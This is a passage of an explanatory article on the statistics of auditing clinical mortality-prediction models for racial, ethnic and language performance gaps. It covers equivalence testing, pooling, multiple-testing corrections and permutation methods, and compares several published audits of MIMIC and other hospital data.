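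The sepsis audit falls far short of showing equivalence. With logistic regression, the AUC was 0.043 lower among Black patients than among White patients, with a 90% interval of about −0.17 to +0.08. The difference is not significant, but the interval is too wide to show equivalence even with a margin of 0.10. Among Asian patients, there were six deaths, and the resulting interval extends about 0.19 on each side of the estimate. Even an estimated gap of zero could not have shown equivalence with a margin below 0.19.

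Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a gap. If the true gap is zero and the comparison AUC is known, a group needs about 1,900 patients and 275 deaths for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.05.

The margin can't be set by statistics alone, because whether a difference matters depends on what staff do with the ranking. A difference of 0.05 means that the model misorders five more pairs in every hundred. An auditor who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can make almost any result pass. A hospital that worries only about worse ranking in the smaller group can run just one of the two tests, by checking that the interval's lower limit is above minus the margin.

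### Confidence intervals

The simplest remedy is to publish an interval for every group, whether or not its gap is significant. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples within each group and skips any resample that contains only one outcome. In a group of 50 patients with a single death, that rule would discard about 36% of the resamples. If the model ranks every death in a group above every survivor, all usable resamples give an AUC of 1, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as DeLong's does.

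Readers can also misuse intervals. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answers 1,443 yes-or-no questions about emergency patients, from diagnoses to death. Its AUC was lowest among the 511 Hispanic patients, at 0.822, with an interval of 0.774 to 0.923. They conclude that the data do not support a reliable claim of a difference because this interval contains the estimate for every other ethnic group, but the estimate for Black patients, 0.929, is just above it.

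Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant, so overlap doesn't prove equality either. A rough calculation gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 for the gap between Black and Hispanic patients. Shafiq and colleagues' caution is still reasonable because there are ten possible pairs of groups, but an interval for the gap itself would have supported it better.

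### More deaths from the same hospital or from others

An auditor can often include more deaths in the test without collecting new data. The sepsis audit tested its classifiers on 30% of patients, which left out 20 of the 26 Asian patients who died. With cross-validation, the auditor divides all the patients into, say, five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. The test then includes all 26 deaths, the standard error falls to about 0.056, and the minimum detectable gap falls from 0.33 to about 0.16. Because the result describes five slightly different models, cross-validation suits a study of a training method better than an audit of a model already in use.

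Adding more years of data helps in the same way, provided that the model and the patients have not changed much. Patients with several admissions then become more common, so it matters more to resample whole patients instead of single admissions. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a paper on blood tests in pigs, simulated repeated measurements of the same animals. When the measurements from one animal were strongly related, nominal 95% intervals that treated them as independent contained the true AUC only 63% to 82% of the time.

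Several hospitals can pool their results without sharing patient records. Each calculates the gap on its own patients, and the auditor averages the gaps. Ten hospitals with six deaths each would have a minimum detectable gap of about 0.10, and detecting a gap of 0.05 would take more than 35 such hospitals. Averaging the gaps is better than combining all the patients in one file and calculating a single AUC, because that AUC would also depend on pairs of patients from different hospitals.

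*Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a review, combines AUCs from many studies on the logit scale. When a study reports no standard error, the review calculates one from the confidence interval or, if that is also missing, from Hanley and McNeil's formula. It cautions that this approach can understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several records or when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

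Reviews like this usually give more weight to studies with smaller standard errors, which is risky when deaths are few. The standard error formula gives smaller values for higher AUCs. If two hospitals each had six deaths and 44 survivors, one with an AUC of 0.9 would get more than twice the weight of one with an AUC of 0.6, which would hide the failures an audit is meant to find. Weighting hospitals by their number of deaths avoids this. If the true gap varies between hospitals, the average is also a poor guide to the gap at any one of them, so a hospital deciding whether to use a model still needs its own figures.

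### Partial pooling across groups

Partial pooling, or shrinkage, uses the other groups to steady a small group's estimate. It treats the groups' true AUCs as spread around a common average, with a standard deviation τ, and moves each estimate towards that average:

pooled AUC = average + [τ² ÷ (τ² + standard error²)] × (observed AUC − average)

When a group has thousands of deaths, the standard error of its AUC is tiny and the AUC hardly changes, but most of the apparent difference in AUC disappears for a group with six deaths.

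For logistic regression in the sepsis audit, a standard method estimates τ at about 0.07 from the five racial groups. The average is then 0.73, and the AUCs change as follows:

| Group | Observed AUC | Partially pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Black | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Hispanic | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Other | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| White | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Asian AUC is still the lowest, but its gap from the White AUC falls from 0.30 to 0.12. The smaller gap is probably a better estimate of what a new set of patients would show.

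The shrunken estimate depends heavily on τ, and five groups are too few to estimate τ well. If τ were 0.03, the shrunken AUC for Asian patients would be 0.74, and if τ were 0.15, it would be 0.57. An auditor should show the results for several values of τ. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* also uses shrinkage for small groups. In the paper's simulations, its usual error rates were clearly wrong for groups of fewer than about 200 patients.

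The objection to partial pooling is that it assumes the model works about as well for each group as for the others, and this assumption has the most influence on estimates for the smallest groups. If the model fails for Asian patients, shrinkage will hide part of the failure until the data include enough deaths among them to outweigh the data from other groups. Partial pooling is useful for estimating the size of a gap and for deciding which groups to study next, but the unpooled AUC and its interval should appear beside the pooled estimate.

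### Merging groups

An auditor can also merge small groups into a larger one. The Asian and Hispanic patients in the sepsis test set had 12 deaths between them, so merging them would reduce the minimum detectable gap to about 0.23. But the merged group has no clinical meaning, and its AUC would depend partly on pairs of one Asian and one Hispanic patient.

"Asian" is itself a merged category. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) divided four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) into 26 narrower ones, such as Korean, Cape Verdean and Brazilian. Using 418,000 emergency visits to the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data, they tested five risk scores on three outcomes, one of which was death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours.

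For each outcome, the study compared how much four performance measures varied among the narrower groups inside a broad group with how much they varied between the broad groups. The variation was larger within broad groups than between them in nine of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure. AUC showed significant differences less consistently than the other measures. For death or intensive care, at least one narrower group's AUC differed significantly from that of its broad group among Asian and Black patients, but not among Hispanic or White patients.

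Estimates for small groups vary more by chance, which could produce this pattern. Movva and colleagues checked by randomly reducing the broad groups to the average size of the narrower ones. The variation between broad groups was still the smaller of the two in the same nine combinations, so chance alone does not explain the result, though it may explain many of the individual estimates. The 500 Korean patients made 774 visits, and at the average rate about 46 would have ended in death or intensive care. That is nearly eight times as many events as the sepsis audit had for all Asian patients, but at an AUC of 0.78 the minimum detectable gap is still about 0.11.

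The records also limit how finely an auditor can divide a group. In these data, 92% of White patients, 83% of Black patients and 39% of Asian patients reported only a broad category. Movva and colleagues kept these patients in separate groups, but many of those in "Asian, not further specified" may belong to one of the narrower Asian groups.

Merging and splitting groups carry opposite risks, but an auditor can use both levels. The auditor can run the significance test on the broad groups, which have enough deaths for it to detect a gap. For the narrower groups, the auditor can report deaths, AUCs and intervals without p-values, along with estimates partially pooled towards each group's own broad group. A Korean AUC based on few deaths would then move towards the AUC for Asian patients instead of the hospital-wide average, which White patients largely determine.

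## Counting evidence across many models and groups

Thirteen of the sepsis audit's 16 classifiers had a significantly lower AUC among Asian patients than overall. These results are much closer to one finding than to 13, because every classifier used the same three inputs, learned from the same training set and ranked the same 50 Asian patients, six of whom almost certainly died. The agreement among classifiers shows that the gap depends little on the choice of algorithm, but it doesn't show that the gap would recur in new patients.

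### How similar the classifiers were

Nine of the 16 classifiers, including logistic regression, rank patients by a weighted sum of age, SOFA and SIRS. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so these nine can differ only in the relative weights they give the three inputs.

The nine classifiers' published AUCs differed little. Three classifiers ordered exactly 131 of the 264 Asian death-survivor pairs correctly, counting ties as half. Five others ordered between 128 and 133 correctly, and the ninth ordered 116. All nine had a significant Asian gap, so they account for most of the 13.

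The three classifiers without a significant gap had somewhat higher AUCs among Asian patients than logistic regression, which scored 0.49. The support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel scored 0.55, the random forest 0.56 and k-nearest neighbours 0.60. Their overall AUCs were lower, which also made their gaps smaller. Even the claim that the gap doesn't depend on the algorithm is therefore only roughly true.

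A formula shows how little correlated classifiers add. If k gaps each have a standard error s and an average correlation ρ with one another, then:

standard error of their average = s × √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k]

With 16 classifiers and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the average is 0.90 times that of a single classifier. A single classifier would reach the same precision with about 23% more patients. Adding classifiers without limit would lower the standard error only to 0.89 times that of a single classifier. Wang and colleagues did not publish the correlations, but they were probably higher than 0.8 among the nine similar classifiers.

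### How many false positives to expect

The audit covered 16 classifiers, so comparing five racial groups with the whole test set took 80 tests. Race, sex, marital status, insurance and language together gave 20 groups and 34 pairs of groups. Testing all of them took 320 comparisons with the whole test set and 544 pairwise comparisons, for a total of 864 tests.

The expected number of false positives is the significance threshold multiplied by the number of true null hypotheses, as *Higher-order genetic interaction discovery with network-based biological priors* explains for genetic studies. If none of the 80 racial gaps were real, an auditor using a 0.05 threshold should expect four significant results on average, even if the tests are correlated. In the sepsis audit, the number is probably closer to eight, because the auditors seem to have chosen the direction of each one-sided test to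 match the sign of the observed gap.

Correlation does change whether false positives tend to occur together. The next table compares two extremes, both with a false-positive rate of 5% per test. In one, all 80 tests are independent. In the other, the five groups are independent, but the tests of the 16 classifiers within each group always give the same result.

| | 80 independent tests | Five groups, 16 identical classifiers |
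|---|---|---|
| Average number of false positives | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of no false positives | 2% | 77% |
| Chance of 13 or more | under 0.1% | 23% |

With identical classifiers, most audits would have no false positives and the rest would have 16 or more. If the false-positive rate per test is 10% instead of 5%, the chance of at least one such cluster of false positives rises to 41%. Thirteen significant results in one group are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

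The size of the p-values matters more. Most of the significant results for Asian patients had p-values of about 0.01, well below the threshold. If the classifiers were identical and no gap were real, at least one of the five groups would have a p-value that low in about 10% of audits. The result for Asian patients is unusual enough to deserve a follow-up study, but chance remains a plausible explanation.

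### Three standard corrections

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, distinguishes two goals of correction. Some methods limit the familywise error rate, which is the probability of getting any false positives. Others limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Both apply to a "family", the set of tests that the auditor corrects together.

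The three best-known corrections work as follows for a family of m tests at the 0.05 level:

- **Bonferroni** compares every p-value with 0.05 ÷ m. It limits the familywise error rate.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ m, the next with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. It also limits the familywise error rate, and it never finds fewer results than Bonferroni.
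- **Benjamini-Hochberg** sorts the p-values and compares the i-th smallest with i × 0.05 ÷ m. It finds the largest i that passes and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. It limits the false discovery rate.

The next table applies them to the p-values that Wang and colleagues published for race and shows how many results are significant in each of four possible families.

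| Family | Tests | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups, all classifiers | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Asian patients, all classifiers | 16 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Hispanic patients, all classifiers | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| All groups, logistic regression | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No result in the family of 80 passes Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%. The closest is the 11th smallest p-value, which is 0.010 against a limit of 0.0069. At 10%, 12 results pass, all for Asian patients, but none of them pass once the p-values are doubled to allow for the choice of direction. When the 13 results for Asian patients are treated as a separate family, 12 pass at 5% even with doubled p-values.

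Benjamini-Hochberg is valid when tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli version is valid under any kind of dependence, but with 80 tests its p-value thresholds are about a fifth of Benjamini-Hochberg's. In the Asian family, where the reduction is smaller, 11 of the 13 results would still pass at 5% without doubling.

A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many hypothetical audits, so it does not mean that at most about one of those 13 results is false. Because the classifiers ranked the same six deaths, chance could have produced all 13 results together.

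### The smallest possible p-value

With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible permutation p-value is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.001, but the Bonferroni limit for 80 tests is 0.05 ÷ 80, or 0.000625. No gap in the sepsis audit could have met that limit, even if a classifier had ranked every Asian patient who died below every Asian survivor. The zeros for Bonferroni and Holm in the first row of the table are therefore uninformative.

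An auditor needs at least 1,599 shuffles for any result to pass a Bonferroni correction with 80 tests, and at least 17,279 with 864. At these minimums, a result passes only if no shuffled gap is as large as the real one, so a practical audit needs several times as many.

Counting the real labelling among the shuffles also matters more after a correction for multiple testing. The smallest p-value in the race table is 0.003. If it came from three shuffles in 1,000, the correct value is 0.004, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0031 for the Asian family, and that family no longer has a significant result. The logistic regression result, at exactly 0.010, also moves just above its limit.

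*Permutation p-values should never be zero* gives a more extreme example from genetics. Suppose researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and none of the genes has any effect. If they leave the real labelling out of the count when calculating p-values, about 30 p-values will be exactly zero and will pass any multiple-testing correction.

### Choosing the family

The audit has either 13 significant Asian results or none, depending on the family of tests, so the auditor should choose the family before seeing any results. A family of only the tests on Asian patients is reasonable if the auditor had a specific reason to ask about them. If the auditor looks at five groups and picks the one with the largest gaps, the correction must cover all five. Wang and colleagues examined every racial group in the same way, so the family of 80 is the better choice for their race results. A hospital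 checking one model needs a much smaller family, with one test for each group it compares.

Using a larger family of tests can be the less cautious choice. Meding and Hagendorff (2023) point out in *Fairness Hacking* that a company may want a non-significant result because it suggests no discrimination. They took a model that predicts the use of medical care and tested it for gaps on 134 binary traits. The gap by race was significant on all three tabulated measures before correction, but on only one after a Bonferroni correction for 134 traits. The correction is appropriate for someone searching all 134 traits for any gap, but a developer who expected a racial gap could hide it by adding irrelevant traits to the family.

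Some methods let the auditor choose a subset after seeing the results. Hemerik describes procedures that calculate a minimum number of real effects for every possible subset of tests, and with high probability all these minimums are correct at once. One common version first tests the whole family using the same limits as Benjamini-Hochberg. None of the 80 results passes those limits at 5%, so this version gives a minimum of zero for every subset, including the tests for Asian patients.

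Correcting for multiple tests makes real failures harder to find, and tests in the smallest groups already have very little power. A missed failure may harm patients, while a false alarm may lead only to a follow-up study. An auditor who uses the first audit to choose groups for further study could reasonably accept a false discovery rate of 10%, but a public claim that a model fails in one group needs stronger evidence.

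### One shuffle for every model and group

Bonferroni and Holm do not account for correlation between tests. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) explains that strongly correlated tests contain only as much information as a smaller number of "effective" tests. If the 16 classifiers were identical and the five groups were independent, the 80 tests would amount to five, and the correct limit would be 0.0102, about 16 times the Bonferroni limit.

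The Westfall-Young method uses the shuffled data to account for the correlation, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate the number of effective tests. In a mortality audit with White patients as the reference group, it could work like this:

1. Keep each test patient's outcome and 16 scores together.
2. Shuffle the race labels once among the patients who died and once among the survivors. Use the same shuffled labels for every classifier.
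3. For each classifier, subtract the White AUC from each other group's AUC and divide by the standard error of the gap. Four groups and 16 classifiers give 64 studentised gaps.
4. Record only the largest of the 64, ignoring its sign.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 10,000 recorded values.
6. For each real studentised gap, count the recorded values that are at least as large. Add 1 and divide by 10,001 to get a p-value already corrected for all 64 tests.

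Only the largest chance gap matters, because a false positive can occur only if that gap exceeds the threshold. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* applies the same reasoning to brain scans, where researchers test thousands of locations at once. The method shuffles whole images, which preserves the correlation between locations. Keeping each patient's 16 scores together likewise preserves the correlation between classifiers.

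The method also avoids the problem with the smallest possible p-value, because with 10,000 shuffles the smallest corrected p-value is about 0.0001 no matter how many models and groups the auditor tests.

A stepwise version improves on the basic method much as Holm improves on Bonferroni. The auditor compares the largest real result with the maximum over all tests, the second largest with the maximum over all tests except the first, and so on. *Integration Analysis of Three Omics Data Using Penalized Regression Methods* describes this version for genetic data, but its p-value formula leaves out the extra 1.

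When group sizes differ greatly, small groups can make a real gap in a larger group harder to detect. A group with six deaths will often have an extreme studentised gap after a shuffle because its standard error is poorly estimated, so such groups could supply most of the recorded maximums. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* describes an alternative that uses the smallest p-value instead of the largest statistic. Each gap's p-value comes from ranking it against its own shuffled values, which puts large and small groups on the same scale. This version needs more shuffles because the number of shuffles limits how small each p-value can be.

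The method's guarantee is strongest when no group differs from any other. Meinshausen and colleagues note that the guarantee needs a further condition if some gaps are real and the auditor wants to limit false positives among the rest. Shuffling race across all five groups may not meet that condition, because a real difference in one group changes the pool from which every shuffled group is drawn. *Permutation-based multiple testing when fitting many generalized linear models* proves that a related method with standardised statistics works in large samples even when some effects are real. No such proof covers several AUCs in groups with six deaths, so an auditor should first check the method by simulation.

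Applying the method to the sepsis audit would require the patients' scores, but a guess is possible from the published p-values. The smallest, 0.003, becomes 0.006 when doubled. It would pass a joint correction only if the 80 tests were equivalent to about eight independent tests or fewer. With five groups and several kinds of classifier, the equivalent number is probably higher. However, the 0.003 is based on about three shuffles in 1,000, so a new set of shuffles could easily give half or twice that value.

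### Testing the average gap

An auditor who wants to know about classifiers in general can average each group's gap over all the models and test only that average, which leaves one test per group. The shuffling works as before. In the sepsis audit, the average gap from the overall AUC was −0.25 for Asian patients and −0.19 for Hispanic patients. The published results do not include p-values for these averages.

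Averaging across the 16 classifiers reduces 80 tests to five and prevents anyone from picking the most striking classifier. However, no hospital uses an average of 16 classifiers. The average gives equal weight to a classifier with an overall AUC of 0.57, which no hospital should use, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. It therefore suits research on a type of model better than a decision about a particular one.

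### Reporting only the model that passes

A developer who wants to avoid finding a gap can try many models and publish one without a significant result. In the sepsis audit, the support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel had no significant gap for any racial or language group, either against the whole test set or in any pairwise test. A developer could truthfully report this and leave out the other 15 classifiers, even though the model's AUC was only 0.55 among Asian patients and 0.71 among White patients. Its overall AUC was 0.69, well below logistic regression's 0.78.

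Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) show in *D-Hacking* how much fairer a model can look on a lucky split of the data. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using ten random splits, and measured the difference in approval rates between men and women. Logistic regression had an average difference of 20%, about twice that of the other three types. In its best split, the difference was only 6.7%, the lowest of the four. A developer who reported only that split could present the worst type of model as the fairest. The study measured approval rates, whereas AUC measures ranking, but within-group AUCs based on six deaths would also vary greatly from split to split.

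The same model can get very different fairness results depending on how researchers evaluate it. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) built 61,440 versions of a model that predicts public health insurance coverage. They evaluated each in 28 ways, changing how they grouped races, whether they excluded small groups and which part of the test data they used. Their fairness measure runs from 0 (equal error rates) to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 results differed by at least 0.9. Very small groups may explain part of this spread, because one version of the measure takes the largest difference between any two groups. Simson and colleagues recommend evaluating every combination of reasonable choices, so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

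Searching for a fairer model is still worthwhile, because models with the same overall AUC can perform differently in particular groups. *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* (Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho, 2026) compared five types of model on 4,377 patients with covid-19 in Brazil. All five had an overall AUC of 0.85 or 0.86. In a group of 964 patients with low white blood cell counts and high inflammation, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.75 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.78), while the other four were near 0.85.

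That difference is too large to dismiss as the most extreme of 25 results (five models in five groups), although intervals from cross-validation can be too narrow. The study is only indirect evidence about racial gaps because an algorithm formed the groups from clinical measurements. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho also retrained the models within each group, so they compared training methods rather than one finished model's performance across groups.

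The danger is in using the same patients to choose a model and to judge it. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) argues that developers can almost always find a model that beats a given benchmark on existing data, and that checking whether the improvement is real requires data held back from the search. Developers can therefore compare as many models as they like on a validation set, provided they choose one before looking at the test set.

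Hospitals can also ask developers for a record of the search. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the traits beforehand. A hospital could go further and require an equivalence test for each group. Trying many models would still raise the chance that one passes by luck, so the developer would have to choose the model before this test too.

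### A test on new patients

Running one test of one model on new patients, with both the test and the model chosen in advance, would do more to settle the dispute over the 13 classifiers than further analysis of the same 50 patients. For example, an auditor could apply the logistic regression model, exactly as Wang and colleagues trained it, to new sepsis patients and test whether its AUC is lower among Asian patients than among White patients. The first audit suggested this direction, so a one-sided test would be justified, and a single test would need no correction for multiple comparisons.

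The true gap is probably smaller than the 0.29 in the first audit, so the new study would have to be larger. The auditor would need about 50 deaths among Asian patients, or roughly 360 Asian patients at the first study's death rate, and a much larger group of White patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10 with a one-sided test. A significant result would be stronger evidence than the original 13, because a chance pattern among the first six deaths could not have caused it. If the new study found a gap close to zero with a narrow confidence interval, the agreement among the 13 classifiers would no longer be a reason to believe the gap is large.

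## Whether other mortality audits find the same gaps

Larger audits of mortality models have not found Asian or Hispanic gaps nearly as large as those in the sepsis audit. In that audit, logistic regression had an AUC 0.30 lower for Asian patients and 0.22 lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients. In four larger audits, the Asian AUC ranged from 0.03 below the White AUC to 0.04 above it. Three of the four also reported a Hispanic AUC, which ranged from 0.01 below the White AUC to 0.04 above it.

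### Four larger audits

Two of the four used MIMIC-IV. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026), Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues trained a neural network on data from the first six hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.897 among 9,806 test patients and ranged from 0.878 to 0.914 across racial groups. In *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026), Ellen, Hao and colleagues tested a 2025 revision of SOFA on 64,015 patients. SOFA is the organ failure score that the sepsis classifiers used.

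The other two come from different hospitals. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* includes a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die in hospital, built from the Stanford records of 212,140 patients. In *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024) predicted death within 180 days for 43,274 cancer patients in New York.

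The table gives each group's AUC, its 95% interval and the number of deaths.

| Audit | Outcome | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White | How groups were compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (sepsis, logistic regression) | Death in hospital | 0.49 (0.24–0.74), 6 deaths | 0.57 (0.32–0.82), 6 deaths | 0.75 (0.61–0.89), about 16 deaths | 0.79 (0.75–0.83), about 180 deaths | Permutation tests |
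| Ismukhamedova and colleagues | Death in hospital within 30 days | 0.88 (0.83–0.93), 33 deaths | 0.88 (0.81–0.94), 28 deaths | 0.91 (0.87–0.94), 69 deaths | 0.89 (0.88–0.90), 608 deaths | Flag if more than 0.03 below overall AUC; no test |
| Ellen and colleagues | Death in intensive care | 0.74 (0.69–0.78), 133 deaths | 0.76 (0.72–0.81), 124 deaths | 0.79 (0.77–0.82), 349 deaths | 0.77 (0.76–0.78), 2,544 deaths | Bootstrap interval for the difference from White patients |
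| *A comparison of approaches* (Stanford) | Death in hospital | 0.84 (0.81–0.86), 663 deaths† | 0.84 (0.82–0.87), 694 deaths† | 0.82 (0.77–0.87), 163 deaths† | 0.80 (0.79–0.82), 2,240 deaths† | Interval for each group; no test |
| Ganta and colleagues | Death within 180 days | 0.75 (0.72–0.78), 373 deaths | Not analysed separately | 0.75 (0.73–0.77), 1,209 deaths | 0.76 (0.75–0.77), 2,268 deaths | Interval for each group; ratios of error rates |

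† Deaths in the full data. The test set had only some of them.

The intervals in the sepsis row are rough calculations. The death counts in the second and fourth rows are published group sizes multiplied by published death rates.

The SOFA-2 audit is the most informative comparison because it has about 20 times as many Asian and Hispanic deaths as the sepsis audit and tests a similar score. The AUC for Asian patients was 0.03 lower than for White patients (interval for the difference −0.08 to +0.01). A gap of 0.30 falls far outside that interval, but a gap of 0.05, which Ellen and colleagues consider potentially important for care, falls inside it. The audit had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.065 for Asian patients. For Hispanic patients, the difference was close to zero, and a rough 90% interval lies just within ±0.05, so the result comes close to showing equivalence.

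Ismukhamedova and colleagues had fewer deaths in these groups. With 33 deaths among Asian patients, they could reliably detect only AUC gaps of about 0.11 or more, so their audit is good evidence against a gap of 0.30 but poor evidence against one of 0.05.

The audits by Ismukhamedova and by Ellen both began with the same 65,366 first intensive care stays at one Boston hospital, so they are not independent. The sepsis patients also came from that hospital, in partly overlapping years, so some people may appear in all three.

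Meng and colleagues also used MIMIC-IV. They tested five deep-learning models and found small differences between ethnic groups. No gap in AUC exceeded 0.08 when they compared groups by ethnicity, sex, age, marital status and insurance. Groups with higher death rates tended to have lower AUCs (correlation −0.92). That pattern does not hold for race in the audit by Ismukhamedova and colleagues, where patients of other or unknown race had both the highest death rate and the highest AUC. Meng and colleagues excluded patients of unknown race.

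Studies of language models have added little evidence so far. The model that Shafiq and colleagues tested had its lowest AUC among Hispanic patients, but death was only a small part of what it predicted. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) specifically addresses death in intensive care, but it also uses MIMIC-IV, so it can't show whether a gap recurs at another hospital.

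### The gap by language

One of the sepsis audit's findings, a language gap in AUC, recurs at a much smaller size. Ellen and colleagues found an AUC of 0.73 among patients whose primary language was not English and 0.77 among English speakers, with an interval for the difference of −0.07 to −0.01. In the sepsis audit, the AUC for Spanish speakers was 0.32 below the overall figure.

The two groups differ because "non-English" combines Spanish with every other language. The result is also one of 14 comparisons in the SOFA-2 audit and would probably not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all of them. It is still better evidence than the sepsis result because it comes from 414 deaths among non-English speakers, whereas the sepsis audit had only 39 Spanish-speaking patients in total.

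AUC varied more by age than by race or language in both MIMIC-IV audits. SOFA-2 had an AUC of 0.85 among patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.72 among those aged 75 or older. The neural network's AUC fell from 0.95 among patients under 50 to 0.85 among those aged 80 or older.

### Calibration and unrecorded race

In the 30-day study, the model's AUC for Black patients was 0.906, above the overall figure, so an audit of AUC alone would have found nothing wrong for them. But the model overestimated their risk of death by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with an actual death rate of 7.7%. For patients of other or unknown race, it underestimated risk by 3.0 points, compared with an actual rate of 16.7%. Ismukhamedova and colleagues flagged both groups for recalibration before any hospital uses the model.

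They did not correct for multiple comparisons, although they examined 18 groups defined by race, sex, age and type of intensive care unit. The two calibration gaps would probably remain significant after a correction, because by a rough calculation each is more than three standard errors from zero. The calibration gap for Asian patients, −1.8 points, is about as large as the one for Black patients but could easily be due to chance in a group of 272.

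Ellen and colleagues also found that SOFA-2 underestimated risk among patients with no recorded race, whose odds of death were nearly twice what the score implied. These patients made up 14% of the cohort but 28% of the deaths. Their 1,293 deaths were nearly ten times the number among patients recorded as Asian. If many of them were Asian or Hispanic, the AUCs for those groups describe only the patients whose race staff recorded. Ellen and colleagues suggest that some patients may have been too ill for staff to complete their records, in which case excluding them removes the patients at highest risk.

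### Results that point the other way

At Stanford, White patients had the lowest AUC. The AUCs for Asian and Hispanic patients were each 0.04 higher, a difference of nearly three standard errors by a rough calculation from the published intervals. The study was designed to compare training methods, so it did not test the differences between racial groups. An auditor would probably have reported a difference of this size as a disparity if White patients had had the higher AUC.

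Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, provide evidence from both Boston and Stanford. They took a widely used neural network that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care and tested it in three stages:

1. On MIMIC-III patients, like those it had learned from.
2. On 6,407 Stanford intensive care stays, without changing the model.
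3. On Stanford patients again, after retraining the model there.

Hispanic patients had a high AUC in the first stage, even though the data came from the same database as the sepsis audit. The second stage included about 105 deaths among Asian patients and 116 among Hispanic patients. In that stage, the model did slightly better for both groups than for White patients, but the difference almost disappeared after retraining.

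Black patients did worse than White patients in all three stages, the opposite of both MIMIC-IV results. Röösli and colleagues regard this as a serious fairness concern, but the numbers behind it are small. The second stage had about 33 deaths among Black patients at Stanford, enough to detect a gap of about 0.13 or larger. For the third stage, the full Stanford data had only 354 stays by Black patients. If a fifth of those stays were in the test set, where the death rate for Black patients was 7.3%, about five of them ended in death.

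A model for extremely premature babies also had a lower AUC for those with Black mothers. *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool* reports an AUC of 0.713 for these babies, with an interval from 0.655 to 0.770 that includes the 0.746 for all babies in the test. The model overestimated these babies' risk, as the Boston neural network did for Black adults, but the two populations differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

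Liu and Luo audited four MIMIC-III models that predict hyperchloremia rather than death. Compared with the overall AUC, all four had a higher AUC among Asian patients, by 0.04 to 0.07, and a lower AUC among Hispanic patients, by 0.03 or less. Chance could explain both patterns despite the small published p-values. The Asian test group had about 19 cases of hyperchloremia, which gives an AUC a standard error of about 0.06. Still, the result suggests that models trained on MIMIC-III do not generally have a low AUC among Asian patients.

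### Very small groups

*Beyond Demographic Balance* shows how much AUC can vary when an audit divides patients into many groups. It split 4,400 MIMIC-IV test stays into 30 groups by combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance. Half the groups had five deaths or fewer, and the AUCs ranged from 0.542 to 1.

One of these groups, 48 Asian men with "other" insurance, was almost the same size as the sepsis audit's Asian group. Six of the men died, and the AUC for the group was 0.88, compared with 0.49 in the sepsis audit. The models and patients differ, but with so few deaths, we can't infer much from either AUC about Asian patients in general.

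AUCs varied less among the larger groups. Four groups of White patients with Medicare or "other" insurance, with 41 to 101 deaths each, had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.86. Black women with Medicare had an AUC of 0.95, based on 18 deaths, and Black women with "other" insurance had an AUC of 0.77, based on five deaths.

Results can be even more extreme in groups that most audits merge or leave out. *Clinical risk prediction models for worsening heart failure events and all-cause mortality* reports a model for people with kidney disease with an overall AUC of 0.875. The AUC was 0.724 among Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and 0.971 among American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Hospitals usually have few patients in either category, so chance may explain both figures.

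### Models for care planning

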